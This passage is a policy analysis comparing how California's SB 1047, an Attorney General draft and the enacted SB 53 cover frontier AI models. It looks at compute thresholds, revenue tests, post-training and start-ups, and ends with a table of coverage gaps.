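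Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its parameters, and each attempt uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. The statute counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, so the better reading includes the attempts. The statute is less clear when a developer runs a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The developer could argue that this computation is part of neither the smaller model's original training run nor a later modification of it. Curl's concern about distillation is a version of the same problem.

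The Working Group had recognized the broader problem. It advised policymakers who rely on training compute to monitor the "rapid changes in how compute is allocated" between developing models and running them, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. SB 53 does not list these changes among the factors the department must consider, but they fit its general duty to assess recent developments.

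The three designs lead to different results for a company like OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can be sure, but suppose GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 operations and GPT-5 used fewer.

- **SB 1047** would have left GPT-5 out. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to reach it, but only if its training compute had cost more than $100 million. For a model above the threshold, the bill was stricter than SB 53 about later gains. It defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means, including access to tools, and developers had to explain how their tests assessed the risks from such changes.
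- **The Attorney General draft** would have covered GPT-5 without any new regulation. Training GPT-4.5 would have made OpenAI a large developer, and its safety protocol would then have had to cover GPT-5 too, unless the model posed no material catastrophic risk.
- **SB 53** treats OpenAI as a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but its duties concern frontier models, and GPT-5 would not be one. OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report for its flagship or apply its safety framework to it.

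The draft and the enacted law differ because one of the September amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill. It spares a company from reporting on its many small models, but it can also exempt the most important model.

The exclusion also weakens the whistleblower rules. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of frontier models. An employee who warned the Attorney General about a flagship model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

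The public might lose little information at first, because OpenAI published a long safety document for GPT-5 before SB 53 became law. But Anthropic supported the bill partly because it feared that competition would tempt companies to cut back such voluntary disclosure. A gap in coverage for a company's most commercially important model fits poorly with that purpose.

SB 53 has a weaker safeguard for frontier models that improve after release. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A cautious company could include a large increase in a model's reasoning time, but the department has no power to overrule a company that counts only changes to the model's parameters.

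### A small company above the threshold

A start-up can train a model above 10^26 operations before it has many customers. At 2026 prices the compute would cost about $100 million, which investors could provide. The company might have a few hundred million dollars of revenue or none at all.

Under SB 1047, a start-up whose training run cost more than $100 million would have been subject to every duty in the bill, including outside audits and a written safety protocol before training. The agency could not have added a revenue exemption. It could only have raised the compute threshold, which would also have exempted richer companies with models of the same size.

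The amended Attorney General draft would have exempted the start-up completely until its revenue passed the limit. The Attorney General could then have used a different measure of resources, such as investment, to cover it. A company with little money of any kind would have stayed exempt until the Legislature acted.

SB 53 gives the start-up the lighter duties described earlier. The Attorney General cannot seek the law's civil penalty from it, but its employees can still enforce the whistleblower protections, which apply to every frontier developer. Courts can award attorney's fees to an employee who sues successfully. For a small developer, an employee lawsuit may be a more serious threat than any state action.

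The revenue test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue in 2026 would have only the lighter duties throughout 2027, even if a new model brought in $2 billion that year.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two allied trade groups wanted the law to judge models by risk and ignore the developer's size. In their September letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, they quoted the Working Group's caution about size tests and cited DeepSeek as a small company that such a test would miss.

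The objection is sound, but the trade groups overstated it. They wrote that SB 53, as amended on 5 September, covered models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but that version required every developer of such a model to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. DeepSeek was also a poor example to use against the revenue test. V3 used a thirtieth of the required compute, so SB 53 would not cover it regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. Covering V3 would require a different measure of the model itself.

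That measure is hard to find. Before training, a developer can know little about the capabilities and uses that the Chamber of Progress wanted the law to consider. SB 53's duties begin late enough that a test at release would work, but the state would need a reliable test for each danger and someone to run it. The trade groups suggested that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks, which would delay the definition until those benchmarks were ready.

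Anthropic defended the exemption in its letter of support, writing that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The first reason is true of small companies in general but does not apply to the start-up, which has already trained a model at the scale the law treats as the frontier. The second reason is stronger, because a company pays for compliance out of its own budget whatever its model can do.

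At present that burden would be small next to the cost of training. A company that can spend $100 million on one run can pay several people to write a safety framework and test the model against it. The case for sparing small firms will be stronger if compute gets much cheaper and university spin-offs start to pass 10^26 operations. Raising the compute threshold might then spare many of them without exempting a small company that had caught up with the leaders.

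SB 53's two levels of duty are still better than the July draft's complete exemption, because they give the state incident reports from small developers. The state would need those reports to decide whether the exemption had become dangerous. Enforcement is the weak point, since a start-up that hid an incident would not face the civil penalty.

### Covering too little and covering too much

| Case | SB 1047 | Attorney General draft | SB 53 |
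|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient model, such as DeepSeek-V3 | Outside. The cost floor stops the agency from adding it. | Usually outside. The Attorney General could add a well-resourced company at the frontier, but not a poorer one. | Outside. Only the Legislature can add it. |
| Ordinary model just above 10^26 in 2028 | Inside if its compute cost over $100 million. The agency could release it on evidence that such models no longer pose significant risk. | Inside if the company passes the revenue test. The Attorney General could release it, but need not act. | Inside, with heavier duties for richer companies. Only the Legislature can release it. |
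| Flagship still below 10^26 after later training | Outside. The agency could add it if its compute cost over $100 million. | Inside if the company has trained another model above 10^26 and passes the revenue test. | Outside. Only the Legislature can add it. |
| Start-up's model above 10^26 | Inside with every duty if its compute cost over $100 million. The agency cannot exempt small companies as such. | Outside. The Attorney General could add a well-resourced company. | Inside, with light duties. Only the Legislature can change them. |

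SB 1047 tends not to cover capable models that are cheap to train, and the agency cannot correct this. It tends to cover too much when a small company trains an expensive model. The agency could correct that only by raising the threshold for everyone, and its duty to cover models posing significant risk limits how far it could raise it.

The Attorney General draft makes the fewest mistakes about large companies, because one model above the threshold brings in the company's other models. It errs by leaving out small companies whose models are as capable as the leaders'. The Attorney General could correct some of these errors without a new law, and could also stop covering companies that had fallen behind, but neither would happen if the office were inactive.

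SB 53 covers a growing number of ordinary models, at modest cost to the smaller companies that train them. It also misses efficient models and possibly a leading company's flagship, and no official can correct either error by regulation.
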